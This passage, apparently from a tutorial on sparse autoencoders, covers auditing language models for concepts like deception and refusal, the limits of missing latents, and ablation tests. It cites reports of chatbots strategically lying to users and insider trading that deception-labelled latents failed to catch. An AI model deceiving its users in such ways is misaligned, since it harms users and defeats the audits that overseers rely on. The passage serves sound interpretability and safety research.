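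Proposed uses of SAEs also include auditing models and finding concepts that bias a model's output. An auditor can check every concept the SAE suggests but won't know about those it leaves out. An SAE can therefore help find a problem, but an audit that finds nothing is much less informative.

### When a latent is missing

If someone searches an SAE for a deception latent and finds none, the model might lack the concept, but Sharkey and colleagues list other explanations. The SAE's corpus may be too narrow, its dictionary may be too small, or the model may represent deception in different terms from ours. The concept could also be split across many latents, or its latent could be mislabeled. A missing latent doesn't prove that the model lacks the concept, since the Pile SAE had no clean refusal latent even though Qwen did refuse.

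Failing to find a latent for a concept is only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a researcher is 80% confident that a model represents some concept, which is odds of 4 to 1. In the London test, the SAE lacked latents for about 40% of the boroughs that the model knew. If the same rate applies here, and a search always fails when the model lacks the concept, then finding nothing lowers the odds to 4 × 0.4, or 1.6 to 1, which is 62% confidence. If the concept is so rare in the corpus that the SAE would miss it 95% of the time, confidence falls only to 79%.

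A linear classifier on the raw activations is a better test of whether they contain the information. On photographs from Imagenette, Zhang and colleagues found that this classifier reached an F1 of 0.998 on its training data, while the best combinations of latents reached 0.897 for TopK and 0.752 for ReLU. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the two methods used labels differently. A classifier also needs examples of the concept, and its success doesn't prove that the model uses the information.

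Finding a latent with the right label isn't enough either. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports that latents labelled as deception-related failed to prevent clear cases of strategic lying. The paper suggests that automatic labels may miss the relevant patterns, or that deception may arise from computations spread too widely for single latents to capture. The SAE's corpus could also be a cause, because text *about* lying is common, but examples of a chatbot deliberately deceiving its user are probably rare in both web pages and ordinary conversations.

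The same paper reports more success with insider trading. The researchers ignored labels, chose the latents whose activity differed most between scenarios, and found some clear patterns in two SAEs. This suggests labels were part of the problem, although latents chosen this way may also reflect differences in topic or wording.

Intervention tests provide evidence about whether the model uses a latent, which labels and overlap cannot. Bricken and colleagues point out that an SAE learns only from activations at one point in the model and gets no information about what later layers do with them. If a latent's effects on the output match the text on which it is active, they argue, that match must come from the model. They checked for this match by removing latents and by fixing them at high values while the model wrote text.

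In the Qwen study, Kissane and colleagues removed a latent's direction d, scaled to length 1, from every activation x at every layer:

$$x' = x - (x \cdot d)\,d$$

On 100 harmful instructions, removing the chat SAE's best refusal latent reduced refusals slightly more than removing the refusal direction. This is good evidence that the latent captures something the model uses, though the other effects of removing it weren't measured in detail.

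Such tests have limits. Lee and colleagues note that changing one latent often affects several behaviours, that the same change can work on one input and fail on a similar one, and that different latents can influence the same behaviour. They also describe an SAE trained on text in which gender and profession are correlated. Changing a latent that combines the two might reduce bias on similar text but fail on text without the correlation. Interventions should therefore also be tested on text unlike the SAE's corpus.

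Interventions can also help when a researcher finds no latent for a behaviour, such as lying in a game. The researcher can replace the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction and see whether the behaviour disappears. If it does, and returns when the reconstruction error is added back, the SAE has probably left out something the behaviour depends on. Random errors of the same size would serve as a control, since any large disturbance might stop a model from lying well. If the behaviour survives the replacement, the reconstruction still contains what the behaviour depends on, and the researcher has reason to keep searching the latents.
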